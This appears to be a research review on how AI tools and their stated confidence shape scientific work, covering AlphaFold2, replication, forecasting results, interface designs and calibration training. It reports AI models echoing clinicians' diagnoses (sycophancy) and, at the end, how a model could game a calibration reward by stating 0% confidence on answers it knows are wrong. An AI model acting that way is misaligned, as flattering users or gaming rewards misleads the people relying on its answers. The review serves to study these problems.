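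Most protein research doesn't involve determining structures. Hill and Stein counted papers on other subjects, such as what proteins do and how they contribute to disease, for 546,646 proteins. Only 8% of these proteins had an experimental structure before AlphaFold2. After AlphaFold2's release, research on the other 92% rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on the 8%, and this relative increase reached 35% to 40% by 2024.

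These figures show a shift in attention, which doesn't necessarily mean more papers. On one measure, the number of recorded papers a year fell by about 39% for proteins with an earlier structure and 29% for those without one, probably because the database's curators take time to add new work. Early-stage drug research showed no clear shift towards the newly predicted proteins.

A prediction can suggest a new hypothesis, as it did in Andrea Pauli's laboratory. The team knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer for fertilisation, but not how Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein whose role in reproduction was unknown. This led the team to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, and they then tested this with experiments.

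*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) also found a move towards unfamiliar proteins, this time in structural work. It counted a structure as novel if the public archive had held nothing closely similar a year earlier. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold2's release. By late 2024, the share was 4.4 points higher than it would have been had the old trend continued.

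The three studies made different comparisons:

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Papers on proteins with and without an earlier structure | Attention shifted to those without |
| Mohnen and Gans | New structures of better-predicted and worse-predicted proteins | More follow-up structures but no more first ones |
| Sun and colleagues | Share of novel structures before and after the release | A long decline stopped |

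The last two results conflict less than they appear to because the studies made different comparisons. Mohnen and Gans compared proteins within the same years, so their estimate would miss any boost that AlphaFold2 gave to all proteins equally. Sun and colleagues compared the field with its own past, so their estimate would include such a boost, but also the effects of anything else that changed after 2021. They mention laboratories reopening after the pandemic and the arrival of other AI tools.

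Comparisons of AlphaFold2 users with non-users are weaker evidence. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) linked AlphaFold2 use to novel structures, perhaps because predictions make unfamiliar proteins less costly and risky to study. Google DeepMind (2025) cites that analysis for an increase of over 40% in novel structures among users. But researchers may choose an unfamiliar protein first and then use AlphaFold2 because the protein is difficult. Sun and colleagues found that structures from papers citing AlphaFold2 started from poorer experimental data, which suggests that people do use it for harder problems.

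### Did researchers respond to the score itself?

In Hill and Stein's comparison, attention moved towards proteins without an earlier structure. Differences in the score can't explain this shift, because proteins with and without an earlier structure had almost the same average score, 87.8 and 87.5. The two groups differed in how much the prediction added to what researchers already knew.

Other results do vary with the score. Sun and colleagues found that the decline in novel structures stopped for proteins with scores of 70 or more but largely continued below 70. Hill and Stein report that Qian (2026) found that, within narrow classes of protein, structural biologists moved away from proteins with average scores above 90, especially when few other researchers needed the structure. Together with the growth in follow-up work, this suggests that a good prediction can make a protein more attractive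 for some experiments and less attractive for others.

AlphaFold2's high-scoring predictions are also more accurate, so researchers who respond to them aren't necessarily responding to the stated confidence. An accurate prediction saves crystallographers work by giving them a better starting model, even if they never look at the score. An LLM's answer that the biologist's compound is 95% likely to block an enzyme may save her no work. AlphaFold2's effect on how much work experiments take is therefore little evidence of how researchers would respond to the LLM's 95% estimate.

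Sun and colleagues propose a model in which cost, accuracy and confidence can all affect what researchers choose to study. A researcher considers her perceived chance of success, the value of a discovery and the cost of the work. The direction of research then depends on where an AI tool most raises her perceived chance of success.

Suppose success on a familiar problem is worth 100 and has a 60% chance, while success on an unfamiliar one is worth 500 and has a 10% chance. If both require the same resources, a researcher chooses the familiar problem because its expected value is 60 rather than 50. A tool that raises the chances to 66% and 20% changes the expected values to 66 and 100, so she switches to the unfamiliar problem. If the tool instead raises the chances to 90% and 11%, the expected values are 90 and 55, and she has more reason to stay with the familiar one.

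Because the model uses perceived chances, an unjustified answer can have the same effect as an informative one. If an LLM sounds most confident about well-studied mechanisms and the biologist believes it, her estimate of success may rise from 60% to 90% without any new evidence. Overconfidence could narrow research in this way, but neither the AlphaFold studies nor the study of 41.3 million papers measured researchers' perceived chances of success.

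AlphaFold2's confidence bands offer one way to separate the effect of the score from the effect of accuracy. Predictions that score 69 and 71 are almost equally accurate but fall in different bands, so a sharp rise in research just above 70 would suggest that the band label was influencing researchers. A gradual rise would leave the question open, since researchers might be responding to the score itself.

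Researchers could also compare how often people began projects from top-band predictions that later proved wrong and from equally high-scoring ones that proved right. If the rates were the same, people were probably relying on the score. If people began projects less often from the wrong predictions, they must have had some other way to judge them.

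## Do researchers check and replicate less?

No published study appears to have compared how often researchers replicate findings with and without AI. The closest evidence is that researchers kept determining protein structures by experiment at about the same rate after AlphaFold2's release. Most of the other evidence concerns quicker kinds of checking, and it is mixed.

*Verification* means checking an AI output before using it, as the biologist does when she opens the papers the LLM cites for its enzyme claim. *Reproduction* means rerunning an analysis on the same data, so she would run the code again on the original cell counts. *Replication* means repeating the study, so she would treat new cells with the compound and count again. If a contaminated growth medium stopped the first cells from dividing, the cited papers won't mention it and the code will give the same result every time.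 She can find out only by repeating the experiment with fresh medium.

Replication was already unattractive to researchers before LLMs. According to earlier work cited in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026), it takes a lot of time, is hard to publish and can be risky for a career, because colleagues don't regard it as original research.

### How often do people question an answer?

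People who trust AI more report thinking less critically when they use it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) found this in a survey of 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI at work. Workers with more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported thinking more critically. If scientists are similar, the biologist will check an answer about her own cells more carefully than one about protein chemistry, where she is less likely to notice a mistake.

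The survey relied on what workers noticed and remembered about their own thinking. Lee and colleagues point out that someone who uses an AI's text unchanged may have thought carefully first. Workers may also have trusted the AI most on tasks it does well, where checking less was reasonable. The survey measured workers' confidence in the AI, which may have little to do with how confident its answers sounded.

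In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 AI answers from conversation records, together with the user's next message. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. A language model classified 28.7% of these replies as either checking the answer, for example by asking for a source, or challenging it, for example by offering a correction. In the rest, users carried on without visibly questioning the answer.

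The table shows how replies varied with the wording of the answer. If 100 users normally check an answer for every 600 who accept it, a ratio of 1.10 means that about 110 would check it for every 600 who accept it. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Strong assertion of certainty | 0.96 (0.84 to 1.11) | 1.08 (1.05 to 1.11) |
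| Expression of uncertainty | 1.10 (1.07 to 1.14) | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.07) |
| Mention of research, experts or another authority | 1.18 (1.04 to 1.35) | 1.07 (1.04 to 1.10) |
| Suggestion that the user check | 1.23 (1.18 to 1.28) | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) |

Confident wording made no clear difference to checking, and users challenged confidently worded answers slightly more often than others. This is some evidence against the idea that a confident tone discourages people from questioning an answer. But the study was observational, and an AI may assert a claim more firmly after a user has already disputed it, which would make confident wording appear to provoke challenges.

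The records also miss much of the checking that matters in research. A biologist who asks for a protocol after getting an answer counts as accepting that answer, whether or not they first read the cited paper and found that it supports the answer. Biswas and Lin left out answers that received no reply, so a user who ended the conversation and checked elsewhere doesn't appear. Users also had little to inspect. About 32% of the answers mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address in the released records.

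Some scientists say they want to check much more than an AI's final answer. For *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, the research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 natural, applied and social scientists. Several compared AI answers with the original publications instead of trusting summaries. They worried about subtle errors in confident answers, and about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they requested and which files it opened.

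Omissions are especially hard to catch. The biologist can open every paper the LLM cites for the enzyme and find that each one supports it, yet never see the paper that reports DNA damage. To find that paper, she has to search the literature herself, which is the work she wanted the LLM to do. Ai2 suggests testing whether AI agents overlook contradictory evidence.

Checking also takes skill, and one early-career biologist in the interviews deliberately limited AI use while learning techniques they planned to teach future students. Ai2 recruited the interviewees through a network from its earlier surveys, so their answers show what some scientists care about, but not how often scientists in general check.

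### Can a forecast replace an experiment?

If an AI can confidently predict a study's result, running or repeating the study may seem like a waste of money. In some fields, forecasts are now good enough to tempt researchers to skip such studies.

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* tested GPT-4 on 70 U.S. survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The model simulated Americans' responses to each version of a survey, and the researchers calculated the predicted effects from the differences between versions. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, where 1 would be perfect. GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. It also did well on studies made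 public after its training data ended, so it wasn't just remembering results.

However, GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects. If the true effect is half as large as the forecast, a study needs about four times as many participants to detect it as the forecast implies. A researcher who relied on the forecast to plan a replication would run too small a study, and might wrongly conclude that the original finding had failed to replicate.

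Complex results are harder to predict. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 simulated participants in 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. The biologist would be testing for an interaction if she suspected her compound stops cell division only in cells with a certain mutation.

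In the natural sciences, models' accuracy at predicting results varies greatly between tests. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, found that models beat specialists, by 81% to 63% according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*. On *SciPredict* (2026), which covers the natural sciences more broadly, leading models were right 14% to 26% of the time and experts about 20%. Experts also scored much lower on *SciPredict*, which suggests that it is a much harder test, so the models' scores on the two can't be compared directly.

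The *SciPredict* models also couldn't distinguish their correct predictions from their incorrect ones. A model that is right only a quarter of the time could still save a laboratory money if it could identify the correct predictions. Because these models couldn't, their predictions don't help researchers decide which experiments to skip.

High average accuracy can hide failures on the results that matter most. Suppose a laboratory plans 100 experiments, of which 90 will turn out as the literature suggests and 10 won't. A model that always predicts the expected result is right 90% of the time and wrong about all 10 surprises. If the laboratory cancels every experiment because the forecasts are usually right, it misses all the results that would have changed its plans.

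Missing a result that overturns the accepted explanation could also do far more harm than the mistake used to calculate the biologist's 90% break-even point. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) supports the idea that surprises are especially valuable by linking a paper's later impact to perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The method analyses language, so it may miss discoveries whose data or methods are surprising.

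Predicting whether a published finding will replicate is a separate problem, because LLMs learn from the literature and many published findings don't replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018. Only 151 claims (55%) replicated, with a statistically significant result in the original direction. A model that predicted success for all 274 would have been wrong about nearly half.

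Researchers could predict replication fairly well before LLMs became popular. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) built statistical models that were right about 70% of the time. In the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), teams could use any automated method to estimate the chance that each claim would replicate. But in the first round, all ten teams scored worse than they would have by giving every claim a 50% chance.

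The forecasts then improved. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that all 15 teams did better than a constant forecast of 50% in the second round, and 8 of 15 did so in the third. In the second round, 78% of the claims in the top fifth of forecasts replicated, compared with 33% in the bottom fifth. In the third, the figures were 61% and 29%. The claims with the highest forecasts in the third round replicated much less often than predicted, although that round covered only 41 claims.

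Even in the better round, the top fifth of claims fell well short of the 90% at which the biologist would skip a test. Forecasts like these would be more useful for choosing which findings to replicate first, which could make better use of replication money. None of these studies recorded whether a scientist cancelled an experiment after seeing a forecast.

### Reproducing published results with AI

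AI can also do some of the checking. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper, look for coding errors and propose additional tests. Some teams worked without AI, and others used ChatGPT as they wished. In the AI-led teams, ChatGPT guided the work and the researchers were not allowed to read the paper, code or data themselves.

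| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

AI-assisted teams reproduced the results about as often as teams without AI but found fewer than half as many major errors. The difference in minor errors was not statistically significant. The gap in major errors is unusually direct evidence that AI help can make researchers worse at checking, and it would not show up in a count of completed checks.

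The trial doesn't show why AI-assisted teams missed more major errors. They may have accepted ChatGPT's account of the code without reading it closely, much as physicians accepted flawed diagnoses, or spent time on prompts instead of on the data. Among these teams, those that used ChatGPT more found more errors, which overreliance alone wouldn't explain, but the difference was not statistically significant. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

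A later study, *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026), gave the work to newer models without a human team. Claude Opus 4.7 reanalysed 180 studies, five times each. It produced usable estimates for 169 of them and reached the original conclusion in 80% of those, but matched the original effect size to within 0.05 standard deviations in only 24%. The model chose its own analysis, so the study also partly tested whether a result survives a different analysis of the same data, which PAA's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026) calls robustness.

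Holtdirk and colleagues could compare the model with human analysts on 82 of the studies. The model's conclusions matched the original ones in 95% of cases, and the human analysts' conclusions did in 83%. The higher figure may not mean better checking, because a checker that always agreed with the paper would never catch an error. The model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones and only 0.11 with the human analysts'. Holtdirk and colleagues caution that the model's analyses may have followed the paper more closely, whereas the human analysts were free to choose other defensible methods.

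The model matched the effect size in 24% of studies when the methods section was hidden and 22% when it was given only the abstract, almost the same as with the full paper. This suggests that it wasn't simply copying the papers' methods. Asking it to support the claim or to be sceptical also made little difference, about 4 percentage points.

The potential savings are large. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce a study published in one of ten leading economics journals. Holtdirk and colleagues describe a project in which 507 analysts took several years to reanalyse 100 studies. Journals could use LLMs to screen many more papers and have people examine the suspicious ones, so total checking could increase even if individual researchers did less. But *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* warns that AI may reduce the work of writing papers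 faster than the work of checking them. As with the growing backlog of hypotheses, the number of checks could then rise while the share of claims checked falls.

### Mathematics, machine learning and the laboratory

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, contrasts fields where a computer can check a claim with fields that need a laboratory. In mathematics, a computer is often enough. An AI can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer can then verify it. How confidently the AI presented the proof doesn't affect the result. Where mathematicians can't yet express an argument in a formal language, the company's Aletheia system has one AI component check another's proof in ordinary language and send back any flaws for revision, though this is less certain than a check in Lean. Thang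 Luong, who leads some of Google DeepMind's work on mathematics, still expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

In machine learning, an experiment is usually a computer program, so an AI agent can repeat it without a laboratory. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes 310 tasks in which an agent has to recreate a figure from a paper without seeing the original. Papers often leave out details, so the agent has to explore different ways to fill them in. The paper cites Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who found that leading agents were good at the engineering but struggled with many scientific aspects of replication.

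Biological claims are slower to check because someone usually has to test them on living material. In the liver fibrosis work, two of Co-Scientist's three drugs succeeded. Gary Peltz of Stanford University had also chosen two drugs himself, and neither helped, according to Google DeepMind's essay. Peltz had decades of expertise and had reviewed the literature, so even a well-informed judgement was no substitute for testing.

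The essay concludes that the gap between proposing ideas and validating them is widening in most disciplines. Google DeepMind has an interest in this argument because it develops AI agents and is investing in automated laboratories, but many of the scientists it surveyed also said that testing slowed their work. Public funders are also adding capacity, including $100 million from the US National Science Foundation towards a network of automated facilities. These laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields, and cells still need time to grow.

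AI may therefore change which checks researchers do as well as how many. If an LLM can rerun the biologist's analysis in minutes while a replication still takes weeks, she has good reason to rerun the analysis first. She would be wrong to treat a successful rerun as a replication, because it shows only that the code gives the reported result, not whether the growth medium was contaminated.

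## Which interface designs keep alternatives in view?

An AI tool's interface could prompt the biologist to think of other explanations for her result, such as a contaminated growth medium. Designers have tried showing sources, labelling doubtful claims, having the AI ask questions, and holding back its answer until users give their own. Most experiments on these designs recorded whether people used an AI's answer well, not how many other answers they considered.

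*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes appropriate reliance as following AI advice when it helps and not following it when it doesn't. A design fails this test if it makes people reject right answers along with wrong ones, as hedged wording sometimes does.

### Deciding before the AI answers

*Cognitive forcing* means designing an interface so that people have to think before they see or accept AI advice. In an early test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In some versions, its suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation. In others, people had to choose an ingredient, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing it.

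When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if the suggestion appeared immediately and 48% with the forcing designs. But the forcing designs didn't improve overall accuracy, and people with no AI did best on the questions the AI got wrong.

Later experiments focused on whether the person or the AI gives an opinion first. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results along with the X-ray, and eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing them.

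The clearest result comes from *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). Trainee teachers in China took part in an experiment in which they read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI advice they saw was misleading. For example, one scenario described a pupil who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished tasks, and the misleading advice attributed the silence to a lack of engagement without accounting for the other evidence. One group recorded a choice before seeing the advice, and another saw the advice first.

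The table shows the share of correct answers in the three studies. The figures for Fogliato and colleagues cover the findings on which radiologists disagree least. For Buçinca and colleagues, the figures for when the AI was right are estimates based on their averages.

| Study | AI right, advice at once | AI right, thinking first | AI wrong, advice at once | AI wrong, thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
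| Buçinca and colleagues | 72% | 67% | 8% | 27% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 96% | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Yan | 66.2% | 65.2% | 37.3% | 53.5% |

In each study, people who thought first did better when the AI was wrong and slightly worse when it was right. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the AI is wrong. The two designs do equally well when its error rate is:

points lost when the AI is right ÷ (points lost when the AI is right + points gained when it is wrong)

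For the veterinary radiologists, this is 2 ÷ (2 + 4), or 33%. Their AI was wrong about only 6% of all findings, so deciding first probably didn't make them more accurate overall. The same calculation gives 21% for the meals and 6% for the teachers.

These thresholds are rough because a small change in the loss changes them a lot. Yan found no significant loss when the advice was good, but the results are compatible with a loss of about 12 points, which would raise the teachers' threshold from 6% to 43%. On AA-Omniscience, about 21% of Claude Opus 5.5's answers and about 7% of Gemini 4 Carbon's were wrong, and both rates fall within that range. The three studies therefore don't settle whether deciding first helps someone who asks such models about established facts. An LLM is more likely to be wrong about an untested mechanism, so the case for deciding first is stronger when a researcher asks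 for a hypothesis.

Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output also weakened the effect of its flags. In the veterinary study, the AI flagged a finding with a red triangle when its confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 48% of the findings just above that threshold and 20% of those just below it, although the AI's confidence was nearly the same. Those who made a diagnosis first reported 40% and 25%. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that the flag itself raised reporting by 24 percentage points when it appeared from the start and by 11 points when it appeared later. This is unusually direct evidence that the display of an AI's confidence can sway experts.

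But the radiologists who decided first rarely reconsidered. They changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. They also found the AI less useful. The procedure added no detectable time, as both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image.

The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave AI advice more weight. On average, they moved about halfway from their independent estimate to the AI's, and they moved towards it whether or not doing so would improve their answer. Someone who starts at 40% and sees an AI estimate of 60% would end up at 50%. Averaging like this can reduce large errors, but people can do it without working out which estimate is better supported.

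### When the AI knows more than the user

Showing the AI's opinion first makes more sense when the AI outperforms the people it advises. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 physicians and a customised GPT-4. The physicians scored 85% when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when it gave the second, compared with 75% without AI. The AI alone scored about 90%.

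The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. But physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Choosing next steps is the part of the task most like choosing a study. Physicians who decided first took about a minute longer per case, on top of roughly ten minutes, but that difference was not significant.

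These results are consistent with Yan's. Half of the advice to the trainee teachers was misleading, whereas the physicians' AI was usually right, so staying close to its answers helped them. A biologist asking about a field she barely knows may benefit in the same way. She is less likely to benefit when she asks about odd results from her own laboratory, because the LLM has only her description of them.

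### Keeping the researcher's opinion from the AI

In the physicians' trial, the physicians who went first pasted their diagnoses into the system along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those diagnoses, but it often repeated them. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen them.

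Such overlap reduces the number of alternatives. Suppose the biologist lists three explanations and the AI lists five. They have seven between them if the lists share one, but only five if the AI repeats all three of hers. The agreement may also make her more confident in her own ideas, although the AI has added no independent support.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, found the same problem in a wider range of models. They tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published medical cases, with and without a clinician's opinion. The models' lists shared at least three diagnoses with an expert's list 65.8% of the time when they hadn't seen it, and 93.5% of the time when they had. Seeing a clinician's list that omitted the right diagnosis made the models less likely to include it in their own, by an average of 5.4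 percentage points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and essentially zero for one version of Gemini 3 Pro.

Sharing an opinion with the model can also help. An expert clinician's list that contained the right diagnosis raised the models' chance of naming it by 20.4 points, though some of that gain came from copying the list. Telling three of the models that the clinician was unsure restored the accuracy they had lost to misleading lists and kept the benefit of good ones.

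A researcher could therefore give the AI her data at the start and her opinion only after it has answered. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* similarly suggests recording the clinician's and the model's judgements separately before either has access to the other's, but describes the idea as untested.

### Asking people to question the AI's plan

Researchers increasingly receive whole plans from an AI, and an interface can make them examine a plan before they go on. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five office tasks, three of which contained errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to say what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no such prompts.

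People prompted to look for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who answered what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from the group without prompts. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback, the opposite of the raw result. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer either prompt. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, but that preference is poor evidence that the questions work better.

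Forcing people to think may also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites studies in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions that frequent alerts fatigue physicians. A biologist who has to answer the same three questions before every routine request will probably stop reading them.

### Showing sources and disagreements

Sources let users check an AI answer, but they also make it look better researched. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Kim and colleagues (2025) added sources to AI answers. People became more confident in their own responses and found the AI's answers more credible. Checking the sources helped people judge when to rely on the AI, but some still accepted wrong answers.

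*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports that, in the same study, explanations increased people's reliance on the AI, while sources helped them reject wrong answers. Both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. This is a drawback for researchers, because asking what else could explain a result is one way to learn about a rival hypothesis.

A link can raise trust before anyone opens it. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues said links made it seem as if the AI had done research. Opening the link doesn't always help, because a source that seems to support a wrong answer can persuade people to abandon a right one. This happened in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues.

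Showing the relevant passage next to the claim would make it easier to check whether the source supports the claim. Several interviewees preferred this to a bare link, and Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which people engaged more with evidence shown within the interface. But this wouldn't reveal contrary papers that the AI had left out. To include them, the interface would need to search for evidence against the answer and show the results in a separate place.

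### Labelling doubtful claims

Warren and colleagues also tested *factuality indicators*, which are labels or other cues about how much to believe an answer. They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some of the answers were wrong. Most answers came with a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a sentence warning that not all the sources agreed. The researchers chose the sign regardless of whether the answer was right.

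Before learning which answers were right, people rated those with high-confidence signs 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those with low-confidence signs 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62, so the arbitrary signs affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. The type of sign made no significant difference.

Accurate labels would help more, but perhaps not much. If the two effects add up, people would rate a right answer with a high-confidence label only about 0.3 points higher than a wrong answer with a low-confidence one. The study can't show how many errors such labels would prevent, because people rated the answers and never had to act on them.

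People interpret confidence labels differently. In the interviews, some took 85% confidence to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean that 85% of the answer was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. An interface could prevent that misunderstanding by stating what the AI checked and what it didn't.

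Marking individual claims may work better than labelling a whole answer. However, Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers. Highlighting also cannot show an explanation that the answer leaves out.

### Having the AI ask questions

A clarifying question can improve an answer by showing what the user wants, but it can also make the user less careful. Zheng and colleagues found this when they asked 180 people to judge AI recommendations for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person then saw one recommendation that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one requirement.

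| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions raised acceptance of good and bad recommendations by similar amounts, so people became hardly any better at telling the two apart. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations now matched people's preferences and people asked for fewer changes to suit their taste.

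Errors were harder to catch in the parts the AI had asked about. People accepted 60% of recommendations with an error there, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. In the smart-lock task, for example, the AI might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock herself, then recommend one that she could install but that would arrive after her deadline. Because she had discussed installation, she may have felt that it was settled.

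The same could happen if an LLM asks the biologist which cell line she uses and then suggests an assay that suits those cells but lacks the control she requested. A question about the evidence might help her more, such as "What would you expect to see if the compound didn't block the enzyme?" Zheng and colleagues cite Danry and colleagues (2023), who found that questions that made people reason about an AI's claims helped them recognise flawed ones.

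### Putting rival explanations side by side

An interface could also present several explanations together, each with an observation that would count against it. This design most directly addresses the risk that the biologist never thinks of DNA damage. It is close to what Miller (2023) calls evaluative AI, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) groups with designs that encourage users to weigh the evidence for themselves.

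The system in the physicians' trial could show a similar table, listing possible diagnoses, who had proposed each one, and brief notes on the evidence for and against. According to the preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the researchers had the AI offer five diagnoses instead of three to broaden the physicians' thinking. But both groups had access to the table, so the trial doesn't show whether it helped. The AI also failed to display it in 10% of the cases where the physician went first.

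The trial also did not measure whether physicians considered more possibilities, since everyone had to submit three diagnoses. The other experiments had similar limits, because the trainee teachers chose from four plans and the veterinary radiologists worked through a fixed list of findings. To learn whether a design keeps alternatives in view, researchers would need to let people list their own explanations, then count the different ones and record which ones people tested.

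The number game offers some indirect support for the idea, since the benefit of having a second category to investigate was clearer than the benefit of having an AI contradict people's guesses. A table written entirely by one model could still mislead a researcher, because it would look complete even if the right explanation were missing. Models also rarely suggest that an expected effect is absent, so the table should always include a row for an error in the experiment.

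### The biologist's screen

In the best-supported design, the biologist records her judgement before seeing the AI's answer. The evidence on copying suggests hiding her judgement from the AI. The screens below also prompt her for what would count against each explanation, but this feature still needs testing. The figures are invented.

She enters her question and data, which go to the AI, and then fills in a table that the AI can't see:

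| Explanation | Her estimate | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The compound blocks the enzyme | 60% | It also stops cells whose version of the enzyme it can't bind |
| The growth medium is contaminated | 20% | Cells given the compound in fresh medium also stop dividing |
| Something else | 20% | |

Only when she has finished does the AI's answer appear next to hers, with space to revise:

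| Explanation | Her first estimate | AI's estimate | Her revised estimate | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The compound blocks the enzyme | 60% | 95% | 75% | It also stops cells whose version of the enzyme it can't bind |
| The growth medium is contaminated | 20% | Not listed | 10% | Cells given the compound in fresh medium also stop dividing |
| The compound damages DNA | Not listed | 4% | 10% | Treated cells show no more DNA damage than untreated ones |
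| Something else | 20% | 1% | 5% | |

The researcher and the AI each contributed an explanation the other missed. The AI named the enzyme without seeing her list, so its agreement is some evidence for the enzyme hypothesis, though both may have relied on the same review article. Her revised estimate of 75% is below her 90% break-even point, so she should still test the hypothesis before acting on it.

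If she had seen only the AI's 95%, she might have ordered enzyme inhibitors and never thought about the medium. But her screen still shows contamination, along with a test for it. Repeating the experiment in fresh medium is quick and cheap, so by Peirce's reasoning she should do that first, even though she thinks contamination is only 10% likely.

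## Can models and researchers be trained out of the problem?

An interface can hide a model's answer until a researcher has written down her own, but it can't make answers given with 95% confidence correct 95% of the time. Developers can work on that during training by rewarding confidence levels that match the model's accuracy. They can also train models to look for evidence against a hypothesis. The results of training people are weaker, partly because few studies checked whether the effects lasted.

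### A reward for honest confidence

Suppose a model states its confidence in an answer as a number q between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One way to score the model is to penalise the squared difference:

penalty = (q − outcome)²

If the answer has a true 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is:

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21

The squared term on the right can't fall below zero, so the average penalty is lowest, at 0.21, when q is 0.7. A stated confidence of 95% raises it to about 0.27, and one of 50% raises it to 0.25. The difference has to be squared because, without squaring, the average penalty would be 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest when the stated confidence is 100%.

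A model trained only on this penalty could cheat by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, which costs it nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, removed that option by adding a point for each right answer:

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

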